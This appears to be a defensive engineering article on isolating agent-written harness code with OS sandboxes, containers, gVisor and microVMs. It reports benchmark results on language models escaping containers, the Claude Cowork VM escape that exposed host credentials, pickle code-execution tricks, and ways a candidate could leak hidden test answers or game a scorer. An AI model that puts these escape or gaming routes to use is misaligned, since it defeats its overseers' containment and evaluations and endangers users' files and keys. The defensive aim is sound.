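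Bubblewrap sets `no_new_privs` and can load a seccomp filter, but it has no policy of its own, so it gives very little protection if the user mounts the whole disk as writable. It also needs permission to create user namespaces, which let an ordinary user set up the other kinds of namespace. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts this by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explain how an administrator can make an exception for bubblewrap.

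macOS has a built-in framework called Seatbelt. A launcher writes a profile of allowed and forbidden operations and starts the program with the command `sandbox-exec`. Seatbelt can restrict files by path, including exceptions within an allowed directory, and it can block network connections. It doesn't limit processor time or memory. Apple's manual marks `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, although Codex still uses it.

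All of these mechanisms run on the host's kernel, so one serious flaw there could defeat several of them at once.

### Launching the weather module

The order of the launch matters as much as the choice of mechanisms. For `weather_tool.py`, it could go like this:

1. Copy the file. The host copies the candidate into a new directory that the proposer can't write to and that will be read-only for the candidate. The file that runs is then the file on record, and no leftover `.pyc` file can take its place.
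2. Prepare an empty environment. The child receives no variables except those it needs, and in particular no key. Willison, in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic on the reason: credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak out of it, whatever the cause.
3. Close file descriptors. Only the standard ones remain, plus any channel that the host provides on purpose.
4. Apply the limits and rules. If the launcher uses Landlock and seccomp directly, `no_new_privs` comes first and seccomp last, because a strict filter might block the calls that the other steps need.
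5. Start a trusted interpreter from a read-only directory. It runs under the rules from its first instruction, so they have to let it read its own libraries.
6. Import the candidate.

With bubblewrap, most of this fits into one command. The paths suit a recent Ubuntu system, and `/runs/0042` contains the copy from step 1.

```bash
env -i prlimit --cpu=30 --fsize=10000000 \
  bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session \
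    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
    --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --proc /proc --dev /dev \
    --ro-bind /runs/0042 /candidate \
    /usr/bin/python3 -I -c \
    'import sys; sys.path.append("/candidate"); import weather_tool'
```

`env -i` empties the environment, and `prlimit` caps processor time and file size. `--unshare-all` creates new namespaces, including one for the network. The next lines build the file system from the system's programs, fresh `/proc` and `/dev` directories, and the candidate. The `-I` switch makes Python ignore the user's package directory, where an earlier candidate might have left a start-up file. If the host runs the command through `subprocess`, Python closes the extra file descriptors.

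The module still prints its four load-time lines. But if `default_city` tried to read a key from the user's home directory, Python would report that the file doesn't exist, because this view of the disk has no home directories. Attempts to contact a server or delete `/candidate` would also fail. Each error would be an ordinary Python exception, and if the candidate didn't handle it, the import would stop with a traceback that the proposer could use.

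The command has no seccomp filter, so the candidate can still make most system calls. The candidate has no access to a language model, so a real harness would need to give it a controlled way to request model calls from the host.

### If the rules come after the import

A host might reverse the last steps:

```python
module = importlib.import_module("weather_tool")
apply_rules()
module.weather()
```

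There is an understandable reason to try this. A candidate that imports large libraries may read thousands of files while it loads and almost none afterwards, so the rules could be stricter if they came later. But they would then miss anything that the module did during the import:

- A directory that `default_city` deleted is gone, and anything it sent to a server has left the machine.
- A private file that it opened stays readable, since Landlock checks permission when a process opens a file, not each time it reads from it.
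- An open network connection can keep working. A filter that forbids new sockets doesn't close existing ones.
- A thread that the module started may remain unrestricted, because Landlock and seccomp by default apply to the thread that requests them and to whatever it starts later. A separate program launched during the import escapes in the same way.
- The rules may never take effect, because the module could have replaced `apply_rules` with a function that does nothing.

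The host can use stricter rules without this risk if a trusted runner imports the approved libraries, applies the rules, and then imports the candidate. The libraries' load-time code runs with more access, so their versions should be pinned and checked. Another option is to apply loose rules before any import and add tighter ones later, which Landlock and seccomp both allow.

Wang and Zheng provide a `confine()` function that applies Landlock rules to the calling process. They intend it for agent programs that give up access after starting. In a scorer, the runner would have to call it before the import.

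### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

A launcher can decide in advance that a candidate may read `/candidate`, but whether to permit a connection may depend on the address the candidate requests at run time. Sandlock, a Linux tool written in about 7,000 lines of Rust, uses Landlock and seccomp to have the kernel enforce the rules that can be fixed in advance. A supervisor outside the confined process makes the decisions that depend on run-time values.

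For a connection to a particular host, the supervisor works as follows:

1. The candidate makes the system call to connect, and seccomp pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor reads the requested address from the candidate's memory and makes its own copy.
3. It compares the copy with the list of allowed addresses. Sandlock looks up the address of each allowed host name once, at the start, so a later change to the name's address has no effect.
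4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the candidate's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address. Otherwise it returns an error.

Step 4 prevents a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. If the supervisor approved the call and let it continue, the kernel would read the address from the candidate's memory a second time, and another thread could have changed it between the check and that second read. Sandlock refuses any operation it can't decide on without such a gap.

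The supervisor can also call a function that the developer writes in Python or Rust. The function receives events, such as the start of a program and its arguments, and can tighten the rules while the candidate runs. For example, it could allow network access while a command installs packages and withdraw it when the test runner starts. Sandlock first stops every thread and process that shares the relevant memory, so that the arguments can't change while the function examines them. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a security check, because hostile code can rename or rewrite the program, so the kernel's rules have to contain the code.

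Sandlock can also collect file changes in a separate layer, then apply or discard them when the program ends. This could suit a search loop, because discarding the changes would reverse the damage from a careless cleanup command in a candidate's permitted working directory. Discarding them doesn't undo anything sent over the network.

Its memory and process limits are weaker than cgroups' because the supervisor counts requests as it intercepts them, and some memory growth bypasses the calls it counts. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy code that accidentally uses too much, but not for an attacker trying to exhaust the kernel's memory. They also exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

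All ten test cases, such as reading a forbidden file or exceeding a memory cap, gave the intended result. Python, pytest and two other common tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. The tests show that the rules take effect, but none involved an attacker looking for a way around them.

### WeightBench's settings

WeightBench's operating-system sandbox, the outer part of the combination described earlier, is similar to the bubblewrap command above. According to Marasini and colleagues, it uses `--unshare-all` with private `/proc` and `/dev` directories. The agent can see only the public files for its task and its own working directory, and it can write only to that directory. Over the network, it can reach only its own language model and a local server that supplies the weights and requires a token. The sandbox also prevents the agent from running compilers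 or interpreters for other languages, which it could use to do calculations that the Python guard doesn't measure.

Each process has limits on the size of its files and on its processor time, with the processor limit equal to the time allowed for the whole task. Since that limit applies to each process, the later audit also compares the total processor time of the agent's processes with the time allowed for the task.

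An agent that starts Python with the `-S` switch runs without the guard, and the audit can only look for the switch afterwards and quarantine the run. The bubblewrap sandbox's rules still apply to that interpreter, because they don't depend on how Python starts.

### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both now include operating-system sandboxes, but the sandboxes differ in what they cover. Both use Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap. Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). It has since moved to bubblewrap with seccomp, and keeps Landlock as a fallback. The change probably has to do with Codex keeping `.git` and its own settings read-only in an otherwise writable project.

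The table combines the current documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Permissions* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Inside, once the sandbox is on | Inside |
| The agent's own file tools | Outside, under permission rules | Inside |
| MCP servers | Local ones run outside with full access | Outside, under separate controls |
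| Default write access | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace and temporary directories |
| Default read access | Almost the whole computer | Not limited to the workspace |
| Default network access | Through a proxy, usually after approval of each new domain | None |
| If the sandbox can't do its job | Runs commands without it, unless a setting forbids this | Refuses rules that it can't enforce |
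| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Separate accounts and firewall rules |

Claude Code's hooks, and plugins that run their own code, also run outside its sandbox with the user's full access. If a sandboxed command fails, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, it can do so without asking. A setting turns off these retries. Codex also lets a command run outside its sandbox after the user approves it, or after a reviewing agent does if the user has chosen that option.

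A sandboxed command can also write files that later cause code to run outside the sandbox, for example when a person opens a terminal that reads a modified start-up file. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to its own settings, Git hooks and shell start-up files, even in directories that are otherwise writable. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

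In its comparison of isolation methods, Anthropic says the sandbox for shell commands isn't enough on its own for fully unattended runs. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. The runtime, still a research preview, applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation to the entire agent, including hooks and local MCP servers. On Linux it determines which paths to protect only when it starts, so it doesn't protect the hooks of any Git repository the agent creates later.

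In a search like Meta-Harness, Claude Code's built-in sandbox, if turned on, would apply to only the first of the candidate's two imports. The proposer's test import would run inside the sandbox because it is a shell command. Under the default rules, it could still read any file on the disk that the user can read, including hidden test answers and key files. The sandbox wouldn't apply when the main program imports the candidate again, because Claude Code didn't start that process.

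Putting the whole search inside one sandbox would protect the user's other files, but the candidate would share that sandbox with the scorer and the key. To protect the score and the key, the main program has to launch each candidate in its own sandbox.

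## Containers and virtual machines

The bubblewrap command for `weather_tool.py` uses the Python in the host's own `/usr` directory. If an administrator upgrades that Python halfway through a search, later candidates run on a different interpreter, and their scores may change for reasons unrelated to their code. A container uses its own files instead of the host's. Docker, the best-known container program, starts each container from an image, which is an archive of a complete file system, including system programs, Python and libraries at fixed versions. Two machines that start the same image run the same software, apart from the kernel.

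Processes in a container make system calls to the host's kernel, and the namespaces and filters described earlier isolate them from the rest of the machine. Some engineers consider this enough for agent-written code if the container is configured correctly. Others think possibly hostile code needs a separate kernel, which means a virtual machine or something close to one.

### What a container adds

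For a harness search, a container's most useful addition is a file system that the host can throw away. Docker stores the candidate's file changes in a layer separate from the image, which stays unchanged, and deletes that layer with the container. If a candidate edits an installed library or adds a `.pth` file, the next candidate still starts from the original files. A careless cleanup command inside the container ruins only that evaluation.

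Containers also fix the weakness of per-process limits. Docker creates a control group for each container, so a single memory limit covers the candidate and every program it starts, and another setting caps their combined processor use.

A container runs ordinary Linux software, so candidates need little or no rewriting. They can import any library in the image, open a shell, compile a program or start a database, much of which is impossible in Monty or Pyodide.

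Docker also sets up the isolation before it starts Python. When someone enters `docker run`, a background program called the Docker daemon first prepares the file system, namespaces and limits, so the candidate's top-level statements run inside the container. Building the image is a separate step that is easy to overlook. If the build installs the candidate as a package, it may execute the candidate's code with network access and without the limits intended for the evaluation. It is safer to build one image with the approved libraries before the search begins and add each candidate's file when its container starts.

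### Settings that undo the isolation

Many images run their programs as root. Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as loading kernel modules or mounting disks, and Docker withholds most of them by default, so root in a container is weaker than root on the host. But unless an administrator has mapped the container's accounts to different accounts on the host, the kernel treats both roots as the same user, which matters when the container shares a folder with the host.

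Docker's defaults are reasonable, and a single option can cancel them:

| Setting | Why people use it | What the candidate gains |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | To run Docker inside a container or use special hardware | All of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, including its disks |
| The daemon's control socket, mounted in the container | To let an agent start containers of its own | The power to start another container with any settings and any host folder |
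| A writable host folder | To edit a project in place or collect results | Everything in the folder, including scripts that the host may run later |
| Root as the user | Many images have it as their default | More ways to attack the kernel, and root's rights in shared folders |
| The host's process or network namespace | To debug, or to reach a local server | A view of the host's processes, or access to services meant only for the host |

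People usually choose these settings because an agent can't do its job without them. For example, a coding agent that works on a web service may have to start several containers to test it. According to Docker's documentation, as quoted on the company's blog, containers "can’t safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon." Docker Sandboxes, the company's product for agents, therefore gives each agent a small virtual machine.

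Access to the Docker daemon usually amounts to root access on the host, so the program that launches the containers is also a valuable target. Docker's rootless mode runs the daemon under an ordinary account, so an attacker who takes it over gains less.

### A configuration for one candidate

The following command starts the weather module without any of those settings. `candidate-env` is an image that the researchers built in advance, and `/runs/0042` again contains a copy of the candidate.

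```bash
docker run --rm --name run-0042 \
  --network none --ipc none --log-driver none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /work:size=100m \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/runs/0042,dst=/candidate,readonly \
  candidate-env \
  python3 -I -c \
  'import sys; sys.path.append("/candidate"); import weather_tool'
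```

- Network. `--network none` leaves the candidate with no connection to the internet, the host or other containers.
- Files. The container's root file system is read-only, and so is the candidate's own directory. The candidate can write only to `/work`, which exists in memory, holds at most 100 megabytes and disappears when the container stops. `--ipc none` removes a second writable directory that Docker would otherwise provide for shared memory.
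- User. The candidate runs under an account number that belongs to nobody on the host. It has no capabilities and can't gain any.
- Secrets. Docker doesn't pass on the host's environment variables unless someone asks it to, so the key for model calls stays outside. The researchers also have to keep keys out of the image.
- Resources. The container gets two gigabytes of memory, two processors and at most 100 processes and threads. `--log-driver none` matters because Docker otherwise saves everything the candidate prints to a file on the host, by default without a size limit.

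The command has no time limit. If the host launches it through `subprocess` with a one-minute timeout, the timeout would stop the `docker` command, but the container runs under the Docker daemon and might keep running. The host should also call `docker kill run-0042`.

Docker applies its default seccomp filter automatically. Some tutorials recommend turning it off when a program fails with a permission error, which would remove much of the protection.

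### The dispute over the shared kernel

Even with these settings, the candidate can make most of Linux's several hundred system calls. The kernel code that handles them is large and mostly written in C, and a single mistake in any part that the candidate can reach may give it control of the kernel. Namespaces and permissions are records that the kernel keeps, so code that controls the kernel can ignore them, however well the container is configured.

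The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that ordinary container separation is generally not a strong security boundary on its own, according to the summary of its guidance in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The centre recommends a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

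Supporters of containers can reply that a kernel flaw helps an attacker only if the container's filters let the attacker reach it. In May 2026, for example, Docker explained how to protect containers on unpatched kernels against a flaw called Copy Fail. The protection combined seccomp with AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux systems that restrict programs by fixed rules. However, someone has to know about a flaw before writing a rule against it. Until then, the container is protected only if its existing filter happens to block the system call the attack needs.

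The dispute matters much less for candidates that are merely buggy. A program that deletes the wrong directory doesn't then exploit the kernel, and the configuration above already prevents the deletion.

### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, gives the candidate something that behaves like a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary program. This program is called the Sentry. If the candidate opens a file, the following happens:

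1. Python makes the usual system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out and hands it to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry deals with the call using its own code for files, memory and processes.
4. If the Sentry needs something from the host, such as the contents of a real file, it makes one of a limited set of system calls. A seccomp filter blocks the others.

The candidate then normally can't trigger a mistake in how the host's kernel handles some unusual call. An attacker would typically need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another to get from there into the host's kernel through the few calls that remain. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. The Sentry doesn't support every Linux feature, though, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

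### MicroVMs

A virtual machine relies on a mode of modern processors that lets a guest kernel manage its own memory and processes without control over the host's. On Linux, KVM, a part of the host's kernel, operates this mode, and a separate program emulates the guest's devices.

Firecracker, a program from Amazon Web Services for running virtual machines, gives each guest little more than a virtual disk and network card, because every additional device is more code that an attacker could exploit. Kata Containers can use Firecracker to run ordinary container images in virtual machines, so a team can keep its existing images.

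If a candidate in a microVM exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control of the guest, which the host can delete. To reach the host, it would also have to exploit a flaw in the device program or in KVM. Firecracker's device program normally runs in its own sandbox, so an attacker who took it over would still have to escape the sandbox. A flaw in KVM would be worse because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

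| | Kernel that the candidate calls | What must fail before the host is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel or the container software |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through a few permitted calls |
| MicroVM | The guest's own | The device program and the sandbox around it, or KVM |

For every row in the table, a bad setting can expose the host even if none of these failures occurs. For example, a virtual machine that shares the user's home folder gives the candidate access to that folder, however good the hypervisor is.

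*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five commercial sandboxes on six properties, including how much of the host they expose and how often their makers fix flaws. It finds clear architectural differences between containers, microVMs and user-space kernels such as gVisor, but not between products of the same type. The type of sandbox therefore probably matters more for isolation than the brand.

In the post on containment that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that it runs code for its chat service claude.ai in gVisor containers. It writes that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself. This is one company's account of its own systems, but it makes sense, since many more people have attacked and repaired gVisor than any in-house proxy.

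### SandboxEscapeBench

Until recently nobody had measured systematically how well language models can break out of containers. Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built a benchmark for this called SandboxEscapeBench. A run goes like this:

1. A virtual machine starts, with a secret string in a file on its disk.
2. A container starts inside the virtual machine. The researchers have given it one of 18 known weaknesses.
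3. The model gets a shell in the container, usually as root, with a network connection but no web search. It knows that it is in a container and has to retrieve the string, but nobody tells it what the weakness is.
4. The run succeeds if the model submits the exact string. A model that escapes is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers' own computers stay safe.

The tasks cover three layers. Four concern orchestration (Kubernetes, the software that manages containers across many machines), eight concern the container software and its settings, and six concern the kernel. Security experts rated each task's difficulty from 1, which should take a professional less than ten minutes, to 5, which should take one or two hours.

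The layers mix bad settings with software flaws. One of the six kernel tasks, for example, depends on a setting that lets the container share the host's process namespace. Sorting the tasks by cause is more useful for someone choosing a sandbox. Eight depend on a setting or permission, five on a published flaw in container software and five on a published flaw in the kernel. The table gives average success rates for nine of the thirteen models, calculated from Marchand and colleagues' results for each task. Each model normally had five attempts per task.

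| Model | Tokens per attempt | Bad settings | Flaws in container software | Kernel flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 28% | 60% |
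| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 24% | 64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 64% | 84% |

The first five rows come from the original tests. AISI's summary of 23 March 2026, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, reported that models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations and that none solved the hardest tasks. The revised paper's results differ slightly because they include two successes by Opus 4.5 on one of those tasks.

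Within about two months, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had solved every task at least once, including all five with kernel flaws. The newer models had forty times as many tokens per attempt, which may explain some of the improvement, since Marchand and colleagues had found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. They now consider the public tasks saturated. Those tasks can no longer measure whether later models are better at escaping than Mythos Preview.

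The results for bad settings are the most relevant to a harness search. With access to Docker's control socket, twelve of the thirteen models escaped on every attempt, and the smallest, GPT-5-nano, escaped on three of five. Many runs in the original tests cost around a dollar. A container with one of these settings does not reliably contain code written to escape, even if a small model wrote it.

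Models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. In two of them, a model logged in to the virtual machine over the network, because it still had a well-known default login. The kernel and the container software worked correctly in both cases, and running the container with `--network none` would have prevented them.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Marchand and colleagues measured Mythos Preview's 84% success rate on kernels they deliberately chose for flaws that became public between 2016 and 2022. Kernel developers fixed all of these flaws long ago, and the models didn't have to discover anything new, so the rate doesn't apply to containers in general. The tests show that containers provide little protection when a search runs on an unpatched host. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model could escape from a fully updated host with the configuration above.

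It doesn't compare containers with microVMs either. The secret string was in the virtual machine, so a model that reached the virtual machine had already succeeded and had no reason to attack the hypervisor. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports no escapes when the company ran all 18 scenarios against the isolation product it sells, but nobody independent has confirmed the result. The test also repeated known container escapes rather than looking for weaknesses in the new barrier.

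The models escaped because the prompt asked them to, so the results measure their ability to escape and give little evidence of how often a proposer would put such an attack into a candidate without being asked. The conditions also favored the attacker, because nobody was monitoring the container.

A candidate harness is a fixed file, but it can usually call a language model and run code. With the model, it forms an agent much like those in the benchmark, which could try something, read the error and try again. The proposer also reads the traces of earlier candidates, so it can learn about the container from one iteration to the next.

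In the longer runs, newer models also sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine while attempting an attack. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended with a broken sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a real crash would attract attention. In a search that evaluates many candidates at once on a shared kernel, one crash could also end the other evaluations and give those candidates false scores of zero. Running each candidate in its own virtual machine would normally limit the damage to that candidate's score.

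### The escape from Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows what can go wrong with a separate kernel. In local mode, it runs code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's post said the first version mounted the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder, so that "nothing else on the host is visible." Willison (2026) praised the post in May because makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them.

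On 23 July, the security company Accomplish AI published an attack on Claude Cowork. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message, and the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. The agent could reach whatever the logged-in user could, including access keys for servers and cloud accounts. Accomplish AI estimated that roughly 500,000 users were exposed.

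The attack needed two weaknesses. A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let the agent become root inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine also had a writable connection to the host's files that only root in the guest was supposed to use. Anthropic may have described the other files as invisible because an ordinary user in the guest wouldn't have seen them.

The kernel flaw gave the agent control of the guest, as defenders of separate kernels would expect, and the shared files let it out. The hypervisor itself didn't fail. On a Linux host with ordinary containers, a similar flaw in the shared kernel might have been enough by itself to let the agent out. The report therefore supports the case for a separate kernel, but it also shows that a separate kernel helps little if only a permission check inside the guest protects the host's files. Anthropic's own post separates the controls that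 would survive an attacker becoming root in the guest from those that wouldn't, and the restriction on the shared files belonged to the second group.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web, which cites The Hacker News. The version of Cowork released afterwards runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for users who keep that setting. Those who run it locally have to restrict file sharing and tighten other settings themselves. A guest kernel without the flaw would have stopped this attack, but an attacker who found another kernel flaw could still have reached the shared files.

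Another report about Cowork is less relevant to agent-written code. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin attacked the Windows version, running commands as root inside the sandbox and removing its network restrictions. Anthropic rejected the report because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That reason is fair when the question is whether a candidate can escape, because a candidate starts inside the sandbox.

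### Shared folders and copied files

Docker Sandboxes had a similar problem with files in August 2026, although it also uses virtual machines. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, says that unprivileged code in the sandbox could write to host folders that the user had attached as read-only. The read-only setting applied to the container inside the virtual machine, but not to the connection between the virtual machine and the host.

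A host can avoid sharing a folder by copying the candidate in and the results out, but copy commands have had flaws too. Imperva's *WP CopyEscape* reports that Docker's command for copying files out of a container could let a hostile container write elsewhere on the host. Docker Sandboxes 0.38.0, released on 6 August, fixed the same kind of flaw in its own copy command. Both flaws were in tools that move files across the sandbox boundary, and neither depended on a flaw in the hypervisor.

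The simplest precaution for a scorer is to assume that the candidate has become root in its container or virtual machine, then list what it could reach. With the Docker command above, it could reach only a copy of its own file and the temporary `/work` directory, as long as the kernel's isolation works. In a microVM that receives the candidate on a throwaway disk and sends back only text, it could reach nothing that belongs to the user.

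## What the isolated code may exchange with its host

The Docker command for `weather_tool.py` gives the module no network, no key and no data, so a real candidate would score zero under it. A candidate has to receive tasks, get replies from a language model and return answers, and some candidates also need tools. Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, acknowledges in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that complete disconnection makes many workloads impractical.

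How narrow each connection can be without making the candidate useless depends on the candidate. A text-classification harness needs past cases and a model. A TerminalBench-2 harness has to run shell commands that nobody can list in advance. An agent that builds software may try to install a library mid-task. In a harness search, though, the host can do a lot beforehand, such as installing the approved libraries in the image.

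### Model calls

The simplest broker for model calls is a small program on the host that accepts a prompt and returns the reply. The broker holds the key, so the candidate doesn't need it. If the host adds `-i` to the Docker command, the broker and the candidate can exchange lines of JSON, a text format for data, through the container's standard input and output.

The broker also chooses the model, so a candidate can't raise its score by switching to a stronger one. The broker should choose the provider's optional features too. Some providers offer web search that runs on their own servers, and a candidate that turned it on could look up answers online from a sandbox with no network access.

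This design requires candidates written for the broker, whereas the TerminalBench-2 candidates call the provider's interface directly through a library. Vercel's sandbox keeps such code working:

1. The candidate connects to the model provider as usual, but without a valid key.
2. The host redirects the connection to a firewall outside the microVM.
3. The firewall decrypts the request. It can do this because the sandbox trusts a certificate authority that the firewall created for this sandbox alone.
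4. If the request matches the rules, the firewall adds the key and sends the request to the provider over a new encrypted connection.

Code in the microVM can use the key for permitted requests but can't copy it for use elsewhere. The permission can be as narrow as a single operation. According to Tuttle, the rules can match a request's host name, path, method, query and headers. However, providers usually expect the model's name in the request body, so these rules alone wouldn't prevent a candidate from choosing another model. Vercel can forward requests to a customer-run proxy that can inspect the body, but the customer then has to write most of a broker.

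With either design, the candidate can still waste the budget, and it can send the provider anything it is able to read.

### Budgets and time limits

The Infinity Machine is a self-improving research agent that caps spending on each proposer run, by default at $4. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) reports adding the cap after one 40-minute run cost $7.15. The system checks the run's cost before every model call and ends the run if the cost has reached the cap.

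A check of this kind can overshoot, because a run at $3.90 may still start an expensive call. The problem is worse if the agent sends several requests at once. Suppose that ten requests of 30 cents each arrive when the total is $3.90. If the broker only compares the total so far with the limit, it may let all ten through and end up at $6.90. It can prevent this by setting aside the highest possible price before each call:

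```python
def handle_request(prompt):
    worst_case = price(prompt, reply_limit=2000)
    if worst_case > budget.remaining:
        return "The budget is too low for this call."
    budget.remaining -= worst_case
    reply, cost = call_provider(MODEL, KEY, prompt, reply_limit=2000)
    budget.remaining += worst_case - cost
    return reply
```

Here the broker would refuse all ten, since only 10 cents remain. It has to finish the comparison and the first subtraction for one request before starting on the next, or it could still approve two requests against the same money.

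A check on model calls cannot limit code that makes none, so an endless loop in `default_city` would not use up any of the budget. On one of Ganesan's tasks, the proposers designed small language models and the scorer trained each one. Model calls for this task cost $9.47, but graphics processors cost about $25 or more, and the session ended when it reached the cloud account's spending limit.

Limits on time, processors and memory therefore have to come from outside the sandbox. Limits that are too tight distort the results. In the Infinity Machine, a fixed memory limit of two gigabytes killed the evaluation of a valid solution, and Ganesan now sets the limits separately for each task. A run that ends suddenly can also lose its work, so proposers must keep a current solution in a directory that the system collects afterwards.

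### Tasks, tools and hidden data

A candidate needs the test questions but not the answers, so the host should keep the test set outside the sandbox and send one question at a time. Mounting the whole test set read-only would prevent changes to the answers, but the candidate could still read them.

The questions can leak too. A candidate could carry questions from one task to the next in notes it keeps in `/work`, unless each task gets a fresh sandbox. The broker's log also contains every prompt, including those with hidden questions, so the host should keep a final test's log out of the traces that the proposer reads.

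Even a score reveals something about the hidden answers. If a proposer could see which hidden cases a candidate got right, it could submit a candidate that always answers "theft" and learn which cases are thefts. In the Infinity Machine, proposers see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, the system also computes a private score that no agent sees. It picks each session's winner by public score and then reports the winner's private score, so the hidden data don't influence the choice.

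Tools need the same care as model calls, because a broker can usually reach more than the candidate can. If a tool called `read_case` accepts a file path, a candidate could request the file with the answers, and the broker would have permission to open it. If the tool instead accepts a case number and looks it up among the training cases, the candidate can't request any other file.

A shell tool can't be this narrow. For TerminalBench-2, the broker can pass the commands to a separate task environment and return their output as text. The commands can do anything to that environment, which the host deletes after the task, but they can't access the candidate's sandbox or the scorer.

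The Infinity Machine allows an agent to ask for a new tool. Another agent writes the tool and its tests, and the system reruns the tests before anyone may use it. The risk is limited because tools are among the files that the system mounts only in sandboxes, so a new tool adds convenience without giving agents more access.

### Answers as plain data

The candidate may have written anything that comes out of the sandbox, including messages that appear to come from a trusted runner, because a runner that imports the candidate shares a process with it. The host should therefore measure time and count model calls itself. Ganesan's system likewise keeps its own record of tool calls rather than relying on an agent's report of what it ran.

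For the task with 215 criminal charges, one answer could look like this:

```json
{"task": 17, "answer": "theft"}
```

The host can check the message in a few lines of code. The message must be under a size limit, which the host applies before parsing, and must have exactly these two fields. The task number must match the one the host just sent, so that a candidate can't answer an easy question a hundred times. The answer must be one of the 215 charges, so a valid answer carries at most log₂ 215, or about 7.7 bits, of information.

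Numbers also need a check. Python's `json` module accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), and any greater-than or less-than comparison with `NaN` is false. A scorer that rejects answers with `if error > 0.1` would therefore accept an answer whose error is `NaN`.

Few tasks have answers this short. A patch for a software project can contain anything, and so can a trace. A JSON parser can read a trace safely, but the proposer is a language model and could treat text in the trace as an instruction. The proposer therefore needs its own sandbox, even if it never runs a candidate.

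### Why unpickling can execute code

Python programmers often use pickle, a standard library module, to send objects between programs. Pickling turns an object into bytes, and unpickling turns the bytes back into an object. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns never to unpickle data from an untrusted source, because the data can make Python execute arbitrary code.

The reason is that pickle data can include instructions for rebuilding an object. A class may define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle stores the function's name and the arguments, and the receiving program imports the function and calls it. This harmless example shows the effect:

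```python
# In the sandbox
class Answer:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this runs in the scorer",))

data = pickle.dumps(Answer())

# In the scorer
answer = pickle.loads(data)
```

The last line prints the message in the scorer's process, with the scorer's access. The candidate could have named another function instead of `print`.

Unpickling can also load a module by accident. If a candidate returns an object of its own class `Prediction`, the pickled data contain the name `candidate.Prediction`, and Python tries to import `candidate` to find the class. If the candidate's file is on the scorer's search path, its top-level statements run in the scorer's process, even though the scorer's source has no `import candidate` line.

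The Python documentation describes two precautions for pickle data. A program can override `find_class`, the method that looks up names, to permit only a short list of classes. This works if the list is chosen carefully, but the documentation suggests considering other formats if security is a concern. A program can also sign the data to detect tampering, but that doesn't help here because the untrusted candidate is the sender.

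Pickle is easy to use without noticing. Potts (2016), in *The fact that multiprocess.Queue uses serialization should be documented*, explains that all communication between processes in Python's `multiprocessing` module relies on it. An example on the Python documentation's *multiprocessing* page starts a worker and reads from a queue with `q.get()`. A scorer that followed this example would unpickle whatever the candidate's process had sent. The module's pipes also unpickle what they receive, according to an official warning that xtreak (2020) quotes in a bug report discussion.

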